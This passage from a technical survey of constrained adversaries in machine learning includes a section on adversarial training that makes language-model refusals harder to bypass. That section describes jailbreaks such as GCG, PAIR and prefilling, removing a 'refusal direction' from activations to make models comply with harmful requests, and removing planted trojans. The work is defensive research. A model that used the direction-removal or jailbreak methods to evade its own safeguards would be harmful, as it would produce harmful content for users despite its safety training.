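The loss of accuracy on unaltered images also varies. The l2 and l∞ networks in Wong and Kolter's comparison lost 4.4 and 5.5 points. In the 2026 comparison by Takahashi and colleagues, ordinary adversarial training reached 83.4%, and the sparse methods of 2025 reached between 82% and 90%, where undefended networks typically score about 95%. These figures come from different networks and budgets, so they give a rough range but do not rank the norms. For tabular data, *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning* (2025)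 finds that adversarial training is the most widely used defence and that the loss of accuracy on unaltered data is a key weakness.

### Attackers who ignore the limit

A real attacker may alter features outside the set that the designer chose. Limiting the adversary during training can even make the classifier more vulnerable to such an attacker, by leading it to rely more on the features that the adversary could not alter. Suppose training against an adversary that can alter only the last two features changes the coefficients in the first example from (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5) to (3.5, 1.5, 0, 0). Altering the last two features then has no effect. But an attacker who can alter the first feature by 0.2 can lower the margin by 0.7, compared with 0.6 for the original classifier.

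Kireev and colleagues tested what happens when the defender is wrong about the attacker. When the defender trained for a budget of 10 and the attacker had 1,000, the attacker made a large profit. They also compared attackers who spend up to a fixed budget on every example with profit-seeking attackers, who spend more on examples that would earn more, as long as a minimum profit remains. Training against fixed-budget attackers helped against profit-seeking ones on the payment data, but hardly at all on the loan data, where one setting increased the attacker's profit. Training against profit-seeking attackers improved robustness to both kinds on both datasets. On the loan data, training against an attacker who wants a profit of at least a million reduced successful attacks by 40% without affecting accuracy. This training leaves examples worth less than that unchanged, because their budget is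 zero.

The defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a classifier that withstands every attack costing up to $100 at the estimated prices also withstands an attacker with $100 who faces higher prices. Underestimating prices is therefore safer than overestimating them, but it enlarges the set of attacks the classifier must withstand and usually reduces accuracy.

A system can also enforce some limits. *FraudBench* notes that a financial system can often reject an invalid record before it reaches the model. If a bank checks a customer's date of birth against an official document, an attacker cannot enter a different one, so masking that field from the adversary is reasonable. A system cannot enforce a pixel-norm limit in a comparable way because it has no original image to compare with the altered one. Checks that rely on the attacker's ignorance are less dependable.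 The 2025 review of tabular attacks describes a defence that adds columns computed from existing ones. Altered records tend to break the rule relating these columns, which real records satisfy, but an attacker who knows the rule can take it into account.

The objection is weaker when there is no attacker. Natural changes such as fog are not chosen to exploit a classifier's weak points, so the allowed set only has to contain the changes that occur. Even a set that misses some of them can help, as the results on unseen corruptions suggest.

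## Limiting an adversary that alters a language model's activations

A language model turns each token (a word or part of a word) into a vector called its *embedding*. Each layer adds an update to that vector, and the running total at each token is the *residual stream*. Embeddings and the residual stream vary continuously, so an adversary can change them by small amounts, as it changes pixels in an image, while the text stays the same. It cannot make such small changes to the text itself, because words are discrete.

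Most research on such adversaries aims to make refusals harder to bypass. Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, but users find *jailbreaks*, ways of rewording or extending a request that make the model comply anyway. The learner here is the chat model, and the correct answer to a harmful request is a refusal. A good defence makes the model comply with fewer harmful requests without weakening its ordinary abilities or making it refuse harmless ones.

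### Why activations, and why a limit

*Greedy coordinate gradient* (GCG), a standard jailbreak attack, appends a string of tokens to the request and improves the string by trying many replacement tokens. R2D2, an early defence, runs part of this search during training. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) counts 2,565 forward passes (which compute the model's output) and 5 backward passes (which compute gradients) for each R2D2 attack. The paper's attack uses gradients to adjust the embeddings directly and needs only 10 of each. R2D2's full training run took 166 million passes, compared with at most 553,000 for the paper's methods, although R2D2 also trained on more examples. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) still cites the computation needed for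 text search as the reason for working with embeddings.

But the adversary needs a limit. Write f for the layers before the point of attack and g for the layers after it, so that the model's output for a request x is g(f(x)). If the adversary may add any change d to f(x), it can produce any activations h, and

$$\max_{d}\; \ell\big(g(f(x)+d),\,y\big) \;=\; \max_{h}\; \ell\big(g(h),\,y\big).$$

The objective no longer depends on the request x. With a refusal as the label y, the later layers can keep this loss low only by refusing whatever activations they receive, including those that a request for a cake recipe produces. Training on harmless requests requires them to answer such a request, and no learner can do both. When Xhonneux and colleagues removed the limit in a test of their finished models, the attack succeeded against every one, including those trained against embedding attacks.

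### Latent adversarial training

*Latent adversarial training* (LAT) limits the length of the change. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, let the adversary alter a single layer:

$$\min_{f,\,g}\; \sum_i \; \max_{\|d_i\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell\big(g(f(x_i)+d_i),\, y_i\big).$$

Casper and colleagues wanted to prepare models for failures that developers have not foreseen, rather than to stop attackers who have access to the activations. One such failure is a *trojan*, a hidden response to a trigger that someone planted in the training data. The trigger can be any string, so a text search may never find it, but a small change to the activations may set off the same response. The adversary can also produce activations that no input could cause. To keep it in a relevant range, they clipped the altered activations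 to the smallest and largest values in the unaltered batch.

The results varied by task. On ImageNet, LAT improved the trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness to 18 unfamiliar attacks by 68% more than adversarial training on pixels did. For a text classifier, its advantage over training against embedding attacks was only 1.1%. In Llama-2-7B-chat, LAT removed the same eight trojans better than training against embedding attacks did on one dataset, but worse on another. Under some settings, both methods entrenched the trojans. Casper and colleagues did not test jailbreaks.

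Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a specific target. For each harmful request they had a refusal y and a harmful answer ŷ, and the adversary looked for the change that minimises

$$-\log P(\hat y \mid f(x)+d) \;-\; \log\big(1 - P(y \mid f(x)+d)\big), \qquad \|d\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

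The learner minimises the same expression with y and ŷ exchanged, plus a term that preserves its behaviour on harmless requests. The adversary may alter activations only at the tokens of the request. It acts on layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, with a separate limit at each.

The table gives percentages for Llama-3-8B. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. PAIR uses a second language model to rewrite the request, and prefilling supplies the first words of the answer.

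| Training | MMLU | Harmless requests answered | Harmful compliance: no attack | PAIR | Prefilling | GCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 63.8 | 100 | 8.6 | 8.9 | 48.8 | 19.7 |
| Refusal training, no adversary | 63.9 | 100 | 0 | 14.3 | 13.5 | 3.9 |
| With embedding and latent adversaries | 61.3 | 99.8 | 0 | 3.3 | 6.8 | 0.9 |

Refusal training without an adversary accounts for most of the improvement against prefilling and GCG. But it made the model more vulnerable to PAIR, and only the version with adversaries made it less vulnerable. That version attacks both the embeddings and the later layers, so the table doesn't show the effect of each separately. The success rates also depend on the grader. A different automatic grader put PAIR's success rate against the original model at 54.0% instead of 8.9%, though it ranked the methods similarly.

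Training against an untargeted adversary, which only made refusals less likely, reduced general performance less. But the resulting model was much more vulnerable to prefilling and GCG attacks.

Training against the targeted adversary also removed trojans without knowledge of their triggers. With one trigger present, the original model's answers scored −6.95 for safety, as rated by another model. Ordinary preference training raised the score to −1.27, and adding the latent adversary raised it to 2.78. The adversary's freedom to go beyond known text was useful here because the training data did not contain the trigger.

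### Attacks on token embeddings

The adversary of Xhonneux and colleagues may move the embedding of each token in a harmful request by a Euclidean distance of up to ε. For most of their models, ε is between 5% and 10% of the average length of an embedding. Their first method, CAT, trains the learner to minimise

$$-\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[\log P(y \mid x+d) - \log P(\hat y \mid x+d)\big] \;-\; \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\log P(y \mid x)\big],$$

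where x + d stands for the altered embeddings and d is the change that makes the harmful answer ŷ most likely. The term log P(ŷ) has no lower limit, so training could keep pushing it down at the expense of everything else. Xhonneux and colleagues therefore cut off both harmful-request terms once they are low enough.

Their second method, CAPO, needs no harmless training data. It compares the learner with a frozen copy $P_0$ of the original model:

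$$\Big(u - \frac{1}{2\beta}\Big)^2, \qquad u = \log\frac{P(y\mid x+d)}{P_0(y\mid x)} - \log\frac{P(\hat y\mid x+d)}{P_0(\hat y\mid x)}.$$

With β = 0.25, the target for u is 2. This means that even under attack, the odds of a refusal over the harmful answer should be e² ≈ 7.4 times what they were in the original model without an attack. The loss also penalizes values above the target, which discourages the learner from refusing everything.

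Xhonneux and colleagues tested five models with 2 to 7 billion parameters. In the table, MT-Bench is a conversation test scored out of 10, and the other figures are percentages. The harmless requests, such as "Tell me a story", are phrased like the harmful ones.

| Model | Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | Harmless requests answered | GCG | PAIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | None | 69.4 | 8.14 | 97.5 | 25 | 40 |
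| | CAT | 67.3 | 7.39 | 65 | 5 | 40 |
| | CAPO | 67.2 | 7.53 | 90 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemma-2B | None | 38.9 | 5.76 | 100 | 70 | 27.5 |
| | CAT | 38.3 | 4.64 | 100 | 5 | 15 |
| | CAPO | 37.5 | 4.58 | 100 | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Mistral-7B | None | 54.3 | 6.74 | 100 | 87.5 | 90 |
| | CAT | 50.7 | 5.81 | 100 | 17.5 | 77.5 |
| Zephyr-7B | None | 60.3 | 7.28 | 100 | 75 | 87.5 |
| | CAT | 56.7 | 5.51 | 99 | 5 | 10 |
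| | R2D2 | 61.7 | 5.74 | 42.5 | 0 | 60 |
| Llama-2-7B | None | 43.2 | 6.27 | 97.5 | 42.5 | 0 |
| | CAT | 43.0 | 6.04 | 95 | 5 | 0 |

Robustness to altered embeddings clearly transfers to GCG, but less reliably to PAIR, which still succeeded 77.5% of the time against Mistral. The attacks used only 40 harmful requests, so a measured rate of 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. The adversary seems essential, because when Xhonneux and colleagues trained Gemma with CAPO but no attack, GCG's success rate fell by only 2.5 points. Training with a single attack step lowered it by 62.5 points, so one-step training did not collapse here as it did with sparse pixel attacks.

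Adversarial training reduces ordinary ability more than MMLU scores indicate. Zephyr lost 1.8 points on MT-Bench and Gemma lost 1.1. The rate of needless refusals also depends on the test. Zephyr with CAT answered nearly all the harmless requests, while R2D2 answered fewer than half. But when Xhonneux and colleagues asked the 5,700 MMLU questions in chat form, CAT refused 217 and R2D2 refused 308, a much smaller difference.

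*MixAT* (2025) points out that altered embeddings generally don't match real tokens. Its method combines embedding attacks with attacks on the text itself, so the model also trains on requests that a user could type.

### Removing one direction

A much narrower adversary follows from a claim in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). To find the direction, one averages the residual stream at the last token of many harmful requests and subtracts the average for harmless requests. If $\hat r$ is the result scaled to length 1, removing it from an activation h gives

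$$h' = h - \hat r\,(\hat r \cdot h).$$

*Refusal feature adversarial training* (ReFAT), introduced by Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, makes this removal the adversary's only move. The learner minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{\text{harmful}}\big[p\,\ell(h', y) + (1-p)\,\ell(h, y)\big] + \mathbb{E}_{\text{harmless}}\big[\ell(h, y)\big],$$

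where p is the probability of removing the direction, at every layer, from a harmful request. The objective contains no maximum because the adversary has nothing left to choose. It needs no gradient search either. ReFAT recomputes the direction every four training steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, which adds about half a forward pass per step.

Yu and colleagues offer three pieces of evidence that this one move resembles real jailbreaks. Successful attacks shifted the activations of harmful requests roughly opposite to the refusal direction. When they restored the component along that direction, the attacks mostly stopped working, which is the strongest evidence because it tests cause and effect. They also found that the direction, when taken from late layers, lowered the model's preference for refusing more than nearly all of 99 random directions. This comparison is weak because,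 in 4,096 dimensions, the best of 99 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.04 with the worst-case direction. If the effect is roughly linear, a direction with a tenth of the worst possible effect would have a larger effect than all 99.

The next table gives their results for Llama-3-8B. XSTest measures how often the model answers harmless requests that look risky. The last column of compliance rates is for an attack that removes the refusal direction.

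| Training | MMLU | MT-Bench | XSTest | No attack | GCG | PAIR | Direction removed | Forward/backward passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65.9 | 7.24 | 97.2 | 10.4 | 27.1 | 29.9 | 53.3 | – |
| Refusal training | 65.0 | 6.85 | 96.4 | 4.9 | 28.3 | 29.1 | 50.8 | 1/1 |
| R2D2 | 64.4 | 6.66 | 90.2 | 4.8 | 22.5 | 19.4 | 43.9 | 2,566/6 |
| CAT | 65.0 | 6.94 | 96.6 | 7.4 | 11.8 | 16.1 | 36.5 | 11/11 |
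| Targeted LAT | 63.8 | 6.54 | 98.0 | 3.3 | 9.1 | 20.7 | 45.0 | 11/11 |
| ReFAT | 65.2 | 6.98 | 97.6 | 7.6 | 13.3 | 11.5 | 10.4 | 1.5/1 |

ReFAT has a large lead in the direction-removal column, as expected, because it trained on that attack. Against text attacks, it does about as well as the methods that use wider adversaries, with better results on PAIR and slightly worse results on GCG, and it needs only about a ninth as many passes as CAT and LAT. On Mistral-7B, it did better than CAT on both GCG (16.6% versus 19.9%) and PAIR (21.8% versus 45.7%), and it answered more of the XSTest requests (88.4% versus 83.6%). The comparison with LAT is less controlled because the LAT row comes from the model that Sheshadri and colleagues released, which was trained on different data.

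Some GCG attacks still succeeded against ReFAT by pushing the model into another language or into colloquial English. This may be because ReFAT computed its direction from requests in standard English.

### Is refusal carried by one direction?

A single direction accounts for most refusals in some models and perhaps half in others. In tests by Yu and colleagues, removing it raised compliance with harmful requests from 28.7% to 92.8% for Gemma-7B and from 41.1% to 85.6% for Mistral-7B, but only from 10.4% to 53.3% for Llama-3-8B. If one direction carried all refusals, removing it should have made all three models comply with almost everything.

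ReFAT can work only if harmful and harmless requests differ along more than one direction, or if the learner can learn a second difference. With only one such direction, removing it would make the requests look the same, and the learner could only refuse both or answer both. For example, suppose harmless requests have activations near (0, 0), while two kinds of harmful request lie at (5, 1) and (1, 5). The average difference is (3, 3), and removing that direction moves the harmful activations to (2, −2) and (−2, 2). No weighted sum of the two coordinates can now score both harmful kinds above the harmless requests, but a network can learn a separate detector for each kind, and ReFAT pushes the learner towards such detectors.

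The learner might instead have found a shortcut, refusing whenever the component along the refusal direction is missing. This would work during training because ReFAT sets that component to zero in harmful requests and leaves it unchanged in harmless ones. The direction-removal attack in the table would defeat the shortcut, since it replaces the component with its average for harmless requests. ReFAT's 10.4% under that attack suggests that the shortcut explains little of its success.

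*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) identifies geometrically distinct directions for different kinds of refusal. Steering a model along any of them changes how often it refuses by about the same amount, and the choice of direction mainly affects the style of the refusal. This is compatible with the 2024 result, because adding a direction shows that it is enough to cause a refusal, while removing it shows whether refusals depend on it. Several directions may each be enough. If so, an adversary that removes only one trains the learner to rely on the others, and an attack on those could still succeed.

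*Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* (2026) responds by repeating the procedure. Each round finds the current refusal direction and trains the model to refuse with that direction and all earlier ones removed, so the model has to build a new mechanism. The adversary becomes stronger with every round, and so does the risk that the model will refuse indiscriminately. Training on harmless requests with nothing removed is meant to prevent this.

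Adversaries limited only by a norm do not necessarily spread refusal over more directions. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, applied untargeted LAT to Llama-2-7B and analysed the differences between its activations on harmful and harmless requests. Two directions accounted for 74% of the variance, compared with 54% in the original model and 49% after embedding attacks. Abbas and colleagues then removed each model's own refusal direction and measured how many of 520 harmful requests it still refused:

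| Training | Refusals after removal | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 20.4% | 16.9–23.9% |
| Untargeted LAT | 16.9% | 13.7–20.1% |
| Embedding attacks | 38.1% | 33.9–42.3% |

They conclude that LAT made the model more vulnerable to this attack, but the difference from the original model is small enough to be due to chance. The advantage of embedding attacks is clear and matches the Llama-3 results, where CAT also withstood direction removal better than LAT.

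### Layer, norm and direction

Casper and colleagues found LAT sensitive to the choice of layer and settled on layer 4 of 32 for Llama-2. Sheshadri and colleagues usually got better results from perturbing four evenly spaced layers. Neither choice follows from a theory, so each new model requires a new search for the best layers. The best layer to perturb during training may also differ from the layer where the behaviour is represented. Abbas and colleagues applied LAT at layer 4, but removing the refusal direction worked best at layer 14 in all three of their models.

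Choosing the norm is also difficult, because activations, unlike pixels, do not share a common scale. Casper and colleagues tried a distance that corrects for this and saw no clear difference. They also note that the size of a latent change is hard to interpret, which makes it hard to choose a limit on principle.

Researchers disagree about whether a direction-based adversary should update its direction during training. Yu and colleagues recompute it because the activations keep changing. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (2025) reports that a recomputed direction was very unstable. It instead fixes a direction in advance, checking that adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests and removing it makes the model answer harmful ones. A fixed direction is easier to check, but the model may learn to refuse through other directions, and removing the old one would then no longer challenge it. Some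 evidence suggests that a direction can still work after the relevant layer changes. In *Restoring General and Improving Domain-Specific Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs Without Retraining* (2026), medical fine-tuning could shift the layer, yet inserting the original model's direction at the new layer cut the success of the GCG attack from 31 to 4.

Between one direction and a full norm ball lies an adversary that may use a chosen set of interpretable features. Sheshadri and colleagues suggested using interpretability research to shape the adversary in this way. One candidate is the *sparse autoencoder*, a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions $v_i$ from a large collection. The designer could then allow only changes of the form

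$$d = \sum_{i \in S} b_i\, v_i,$$

where S is the set of permitted features, much like a mask on the columns of a table. The difficulty is whether the features mean what their labels suggest. Narayanaswamy, Thopalli and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Robustness In Sparse Autoencoders via Masked Regularization*, describe *absorption*, in which a specific feature takes over cases that a general one should cover. A feature for "harmful request" might stay silent on requests about weapons because a weapons feature has absorbed them. An adversary limited to the general feature would then leave those requests untouched, and the learner would get no practice in refusing them under attack. Narayanaswamy and colleagues reduce absorption by randomly replacing tokens while training the autoencoder, which breaks up the co-occurrences that cause it.

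## Setting the strength of the limit and selecting a model

Any limit on an adversary has a setting that controls how tight it is. For BR-DRO, that setting is mainly the penalty β on the weighting adversary's code or coefficients. If β is too low, the adversary goes back to singling out odd examples, and if it is too high, the adversary can't put enough weight on the groups that matter. Theory explains why a tighter limit makes the worst case easier to estimate, but it doesn't give a usable value for β, so developers have to choose one using validation data.

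### How the bitrate affects estimation

*Bitrate-Constrained DRO* proves a bound for an adversary with a budget of γ nats that may raise an example's weight to at most 1/α, as in CVaR DRO. Let ĥ be the learner with the lowest worst-case loss on n training examples, and let R(h, w) be the true loss of a learner h under the weighting w. With probability at least 1 − ρ,

$$\max_{w\in\mathcal{W}(\gamma)} R(\hat h, w) \;\lesssim\; R^*(\gamma) + \frac{M}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\gamma + \log\frac{1}{\rho} + (k+1)\log\frac{L^2 n}{\gamma} + \log n}{2n-1}}.$$

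The symbol ≲ means that the formula leaves out constant factors.

| Term | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Left-hand side | The trained learner's true worst-case loss over all allowed weightings |
| R*(γ) | The lowest worst-case loss that any learner of this type could reach with unlimited data |
| M/α | The largest possible loss, M, times the largest possible weight |
| γ | The adversary's freedom to choose a weighting |
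| log(1/ρ) | The cost of greater certainty that the bound holds |
| (k + 1) log(L²n/γ) | The learner's freedom: it has k parameters, the threshold η adds one more, and L limits how fast the loss changes as the parameters move |
| log n | A small extra term that comes from the proof |
| 2n − 1 | The amount of data |

Suppose losses lie between 0 and 1, α is 10%, and there are 10,000 examples. The adversary's part of the error is then

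$$10\sqrt{\frac{\gamma}{19{,}999}},$$

which is about 0.16 for a bitrate of 5 and 1.6 for a bitrate of 500. The bound is empty in the latter case, because no loss can exceed 1 anyway. In the earlier example with ten yes-or-no attributes, a rule that used one attribute took 5.3 bits, or 3.7 nats, and an arbitrary rule took 1,025 bits, or 710 nats. These give errors of 0.14 and 1.9.

The loss measured on the data is close to the true loss when the learner and the weighting rule are fixed in advance. But the adversary picks its rule after seeing the data, so the proof uses a *PAC-Bayes* inequality, which allows for this choice by adding the KL divergence between the adversary's distribution over rules and a prior fixed beforehand. Because the learner also depends on the data, the proof covers its parameter space with a fine grid and shows that the inequality holds at every grid point at once,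 which produces the term with k.

The learner's part of the bound is usually larger than the adversary's. With only ten parameters, L = 1 and γ = 5, it alone contributes an error of 0.65. BR-DRO's image experiments use a network with about 25 million parameters, for which the same formula gives an error in the hundreds, so limiting the adversary cannot make the bound useful there.

The paper gives a similar bound for Group DRO, with the logarithm of the number of groups in place of γ. For the four groups in Waterbirds, this logarithm is 1.4 nats. However, the bound divides by the total number of examples, whereas a group's average loss depends only on its own examples. For waterbirds on land, which make up 56 of the 4,795 training images, the error is about nine times as large as the bound gives.

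### Pessimism and convergence

A learner can be a poor choice even if its worst case is estimated well, because the worst case may consist of mislabelled examples. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* therefore also bounds pessimism, which it defines as the largest gap, across all allowed weightings, between the robust learner and the best learner for that weighting alone.

When the adversary is limited to a small ball of kernel functions, the pessimism is at most proportional to the ball's radius. This result requires a radius of at most 1 and a kernel whose more complicated components fade quickly. Under these conditions, the estimation error also falls roughly as 1/n instead of 1/√n, so four times as much data cuts it to about a quarter instead of a half. But the proof of the pessimism bound uses only the overall size of the weights. Halving every weight halves the bound without changing the relative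 emphasis on different examples, so a small bound does not show that the adversary has picked a sensible group.

The other result, about training, assumes a convex loss and an adversary whose *VC dimension* is proportional to γ. The VC dimension of a class of rules is the size of the largest set of examples that the class can divide in every possible way. With n examples, this adversary can pick out only about $n^{\gamma}$ different groups, instead of all $2^n$. The learner follows a strategy that does nearly as well over time as its best fixed choice, and the adversary gives each group a weight that grows exponentially with its accumulated loss. After T steps, the averages of both players' choices are within about $\sqrt{\gamma \log n / T}$ of the game's solution, so doubling γ doubles the number of steps needed for the same precision.

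The paper also bounds the pessimism of this solution by a multiple of $(M/\alpha)(1 - 1/n^{\gamma})$. With 10,000 examples and $\gamma = 1$, the factor $1 - 1/n^{\gamma}$ is 0.9999, so the bound is informative only for $\gamma$ close to zero.

These results cover only the shifts that the adversary can represent with its allowed weightings. They also don't cover the deep networks used in practice, because the loss of such a network is not convex in its parameters, and training takes single gradient steps and keeps the final network instead of an average. BR-DRO's adversary also uses features that the learner has fitted to the same data, although the theory requires a prior chosen without the data.

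Even where the estimation bound applies, a developer cannot use it to decide when to stop tightening the limit. Both R*(γ) and the adversary's part of the error shrink as γ falls. If the limit is too tight, the real shift may fall outside the allowed class, and no term in the bound measures that harm. For the same reason, comparing models by their worst-case loss under their own adversaries is misleading. A model trained with a stronger penalty is tested against a weaker adversary and can look better without being more robust, so a fair comparison needs the same test for every model.

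### Sweeping the penalty

The usual approach is to train with several values of β and compare the results. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* did this for both the bottleneck and the l2 penalty. On Waterbirds and CelebA, worst-group accuracy exceeded that of CVaR DRO only when the penalty was strong. The effect was weaker on Camelyon17, plausibly because reweighting cannot create images from the new hospital.

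The table gives the settings that the paper finally chose. The threshold is the share of examples whose loss is above η.

| Setting | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments | FMoW | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β, bottleneck | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| β, l2 penalty | 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 0.02 | 0.005 |
| Threshold | 5% | 5% | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Adversary's learning rate | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.001 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

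The bottleneck penalty is strongest on Waterbirds and CelebA, where one known spurious feature causes most of the failures, and 20 times weaker on FMoW and Camelyon17. The l2 penalty is highest on FMoW, where the bottleneck penalty is lowest, so a good value for one doesn't predict a good value for the other. The adversary's learning rate also varies by a factor of 50, so a sweep over β alone may miss good combinations.

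It helps to include both extremes of β in a sweep. A run with β = 0 shows what the adversary does without a penalty. With a very strong bottleneck penalty, the adversary can change only the weight of whole labels. This second run is an important control because a simple label-balancing baseline comes within about half a point of the bottleneck version's worst-group accuracy on both Waterbirds and CelebA. If the best β does no better than a run whose weights depend only on the label, letting the adversary use features has not helped.

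Spacing the values between the extremes by a constant factor, such as three, makes sense because the chosen settings span more than one order of magnitude. The effect of the penalty also depends on the scale of the loss. With β = 0.1, each nat in the adversary's code must raise the weighted loss by at least 0.1 to be worthwhile, so doubling the loss function has the same effect on the adversary's choices as halving β.

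### Choosing a model with few or no group labels

A sweep produces many models, and how a developer chooses among them can matter more than the training method. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* tested this by varying the share p of minority validation examples with known group labels. For p = 0, it chose the settings with the highest average validation accuracy. For larger values, it used a mean, weighted by p, of average accuracy and worst-group accuracy on the labelled minority examples. The table gives the worst-group test accuracy of the chosen models, in percent.

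| Dataset | Group labels available | JTT | CVaR DRO | BR-DRO, bottleneck | BR-DRO, l2 penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | None | 62.7 | 63.9 | 69.3 | 68.9 |
| Waterbirds | 2% | 73.9 | 65.8 | 77.6 | 75.2 |
| Waterbirds | 5% | 77.3 | 72.6 | 76.1 | 79.4 |
| Waterbirds | 10% | 84.4 | 74.1 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| CelebA | None | 42.1 | 33.6 | 52.4 | 55.8 |
| CelebA | 2% | 68.3 | 40.4 | 71.2 | 63.5 |
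| CelebA | 5% | 80.5 | 60.4 | 80.3 | 74.6 |
| CelebA | 10% | 80.3 | 63.2 | 79.9 | 80.4 |

Without group labels, BR-DRO with a bottleneck beats JTT by 6.6 points on Waterbirds and 10.3 points on CelebA. With 10% of the labels, the two methods are within half a point of each other on both datasets. Those labels improve BR-DRO by 15.6 points on Waterbirds and 27.5 points on CelebA, far more than the difference between the methods. Small differences may be due to chance, since the table doesn't show the spread between runs. For example, the bottleneck version does worse on Waterbirds with 5% of the labels than with 2%.

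These results weaken the claim that BR-DRO needs no group labels. It needs none for the training examples, but it performs best with settings chosen by looking at the groups used in the test. On Waterbirds, the version tuned without group labels scores slightly below the 71.0% that the paper reports for ERM, although the ERM model may have benefited from tuning on group labels. Developers can label a group only if they already know it matters, whereas the method is meant for groups that nobody has identified.

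A validation set can contain group information even without group labels. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* notes that a balanced validation set is enough for decent performance on some datasets. In a balanced set, rare groups count as much as the others toward average accuracy, so selecting on that average favors models that do well on them. But balancing the set requires knowing the groups. In an ordinary random sample, rare groups hardly affect the average, so a developer without group labels should expect selection to be harder.

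The remaining advantage is mainly that labelling a few hundred validation examples is much cheaper than labelling the 162,770 training portraits in CelebA. If no group labels are available, developers can compare models using the worst-subpopulation test of Li and colleagues described earlier, though they still have to choose the attributes.

### When the validation groups are tiny

Group labels help little when there are very few examples to label. Delzer and Bender deliberately created this situation with datasets of 1,000 images, 200 of them for validation. Their rarest groups had two validation images each, so the measured accuracy for such a group could only be 0%, 50% or 100%.

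When a group has only two images, a model that is right 60% of the time on that group has a 36% chance of getting both right, and one that is right 90% of the time has a 19% chance of getting at least one wrong. If a sweep includes 20 models with 60% accuracy and their mistakes are independent, about seven will have a perfect score. More examples reduce this problem, but slowly. For a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error is 28 percentage points with two examples, 13 with ten and 4 with a hundred.

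Delzer and Bender found that validation accuracy was consistently too optimistic and sometimes favoured the wrong settings. They tested a method that removes the direction of the spurious feature from the activations on Follicles, a set of microscope images of ovarian follicles in which the smallest group had about a dozen validation images. The settings with the best validation score averaged 76.6% accuracy across groups on the test data, while different settings would have reached 81.1%. In two other cases, Group DRO did better with group labels inferred by an algorithm than with the true labels. Delzer and Bender attribute such reversals mostly to the tiny validation groups.

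They also tested *Counterfactual Knowledge Distillation*, which selects a model without group labels. A generator alters each image just enough to change the model's prediction, and a teacher then judges whether the altered image belongs to the new class. If a model relies on a watermark to recognise smiles, for example, the generator may change the watermark instead of the mouth, and the teacher will reject the new class. The selection score is the share of altered images whose new class the teacher accepts. The method still needs supervision from the teacher, which in these experiments was a second model trained on data in which all groups were equally common. A human expert in its place would have had to judge four altered versions of every training and validation image.

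### Why weights stop mattering

A weighting adversary can find the right group and still have little effect on the final model. Most classifiers train with a loss that falls exponentially as the margin m grows, where m measures how far an example lies on the correct side of the decision boundary. Giving such an example a weight w has the same effect as reducing its margin by a fixed amount:

$$w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

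A weight of 10 is equivalent to reducing the margin by 2.3, which is large when margins are around 3 but negligible when they are around 100. Once a network classifies every training example correctly, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, which increases all the margins.

Suppose there is one positive example at x = 1 and one negative example at x = −1, and a classifier scores x as ax + b. With equal weights, the boundary is at 0. If the positive example has a weight of 10, the best b for a given a is ½ ln 10 ≈ 1.15, and the boundary moves to −1.15/a. The last column shows the result for a loss of 1/m, which falls much more slowly.

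| Coefficient a | Boundary, exponential loss | Boundary, loss of 1/m |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.58 | −0.52 |
| 5 | −0.23 | −0.52 |
| 20 | −0.06 | −0.52 |
| 100 | −0.01 | −0.52 |

With the exponential loss, the boundary returns to the middle as a grows, as if the example had no extra weight.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021) prove in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning* that, when a linear boundary can separate the classes perfectly, a linear classifier approaches the boundary with the largest possible margin whatever the weights, provided that they all lie between two positive limits. The weights affect only how quickly it gets there. After t training steps, its distance from that solution is at most proportional to 1/log t. If the distance shrinks at this rate, it takes until step 1,000,000 to fall to half its value at step 1,000, so the weights can still influence a model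 for much of a realistic training run.

The theorem also has two useful exceptions. If no boundary can separate the classes, the weights continue to affect the solution for the part of the data that is not separable. The other exception is a weight of exactly zero, which removes the example. Dropping examples from common groups can therefore have a lasting effect where raising the weights of rare ones does not.

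Experiments on neural networks agree with the theory. *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?* (2018) found that importance weights had less influence as training went on, across various networks, tasks and datasets. An l2 penalty on the learner's parameters restored some of that influence, as did batch normalisation, which rescales activations using each batch's mean and spread. Dropout, which randomly switches off units, did not. According to *A Short Survey on Importance Weighting for Machine Learning* (2024), the amount restored also depends on parameters unrelated to the importance weights.

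These results are about weights fixed in advance, but a learned adversary faces the same problem. Xu and colleagues report that jointly trained weights first correlate strongly with how hard each example is, and then lose their influence. In BR-DRO, the penalty adds to this effect, because a fixed β becomes stricter as training lowers the losses. In the earlier example, a code added a penalty of 0.23 and raised an image's weight by 0.4, so using it helps the adversary only if the image's loss exceeds the threshold by at least 0.58. Once the learner has reduced every loss below 0.1, no image meets that condition.

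### Early stopping and regularisation

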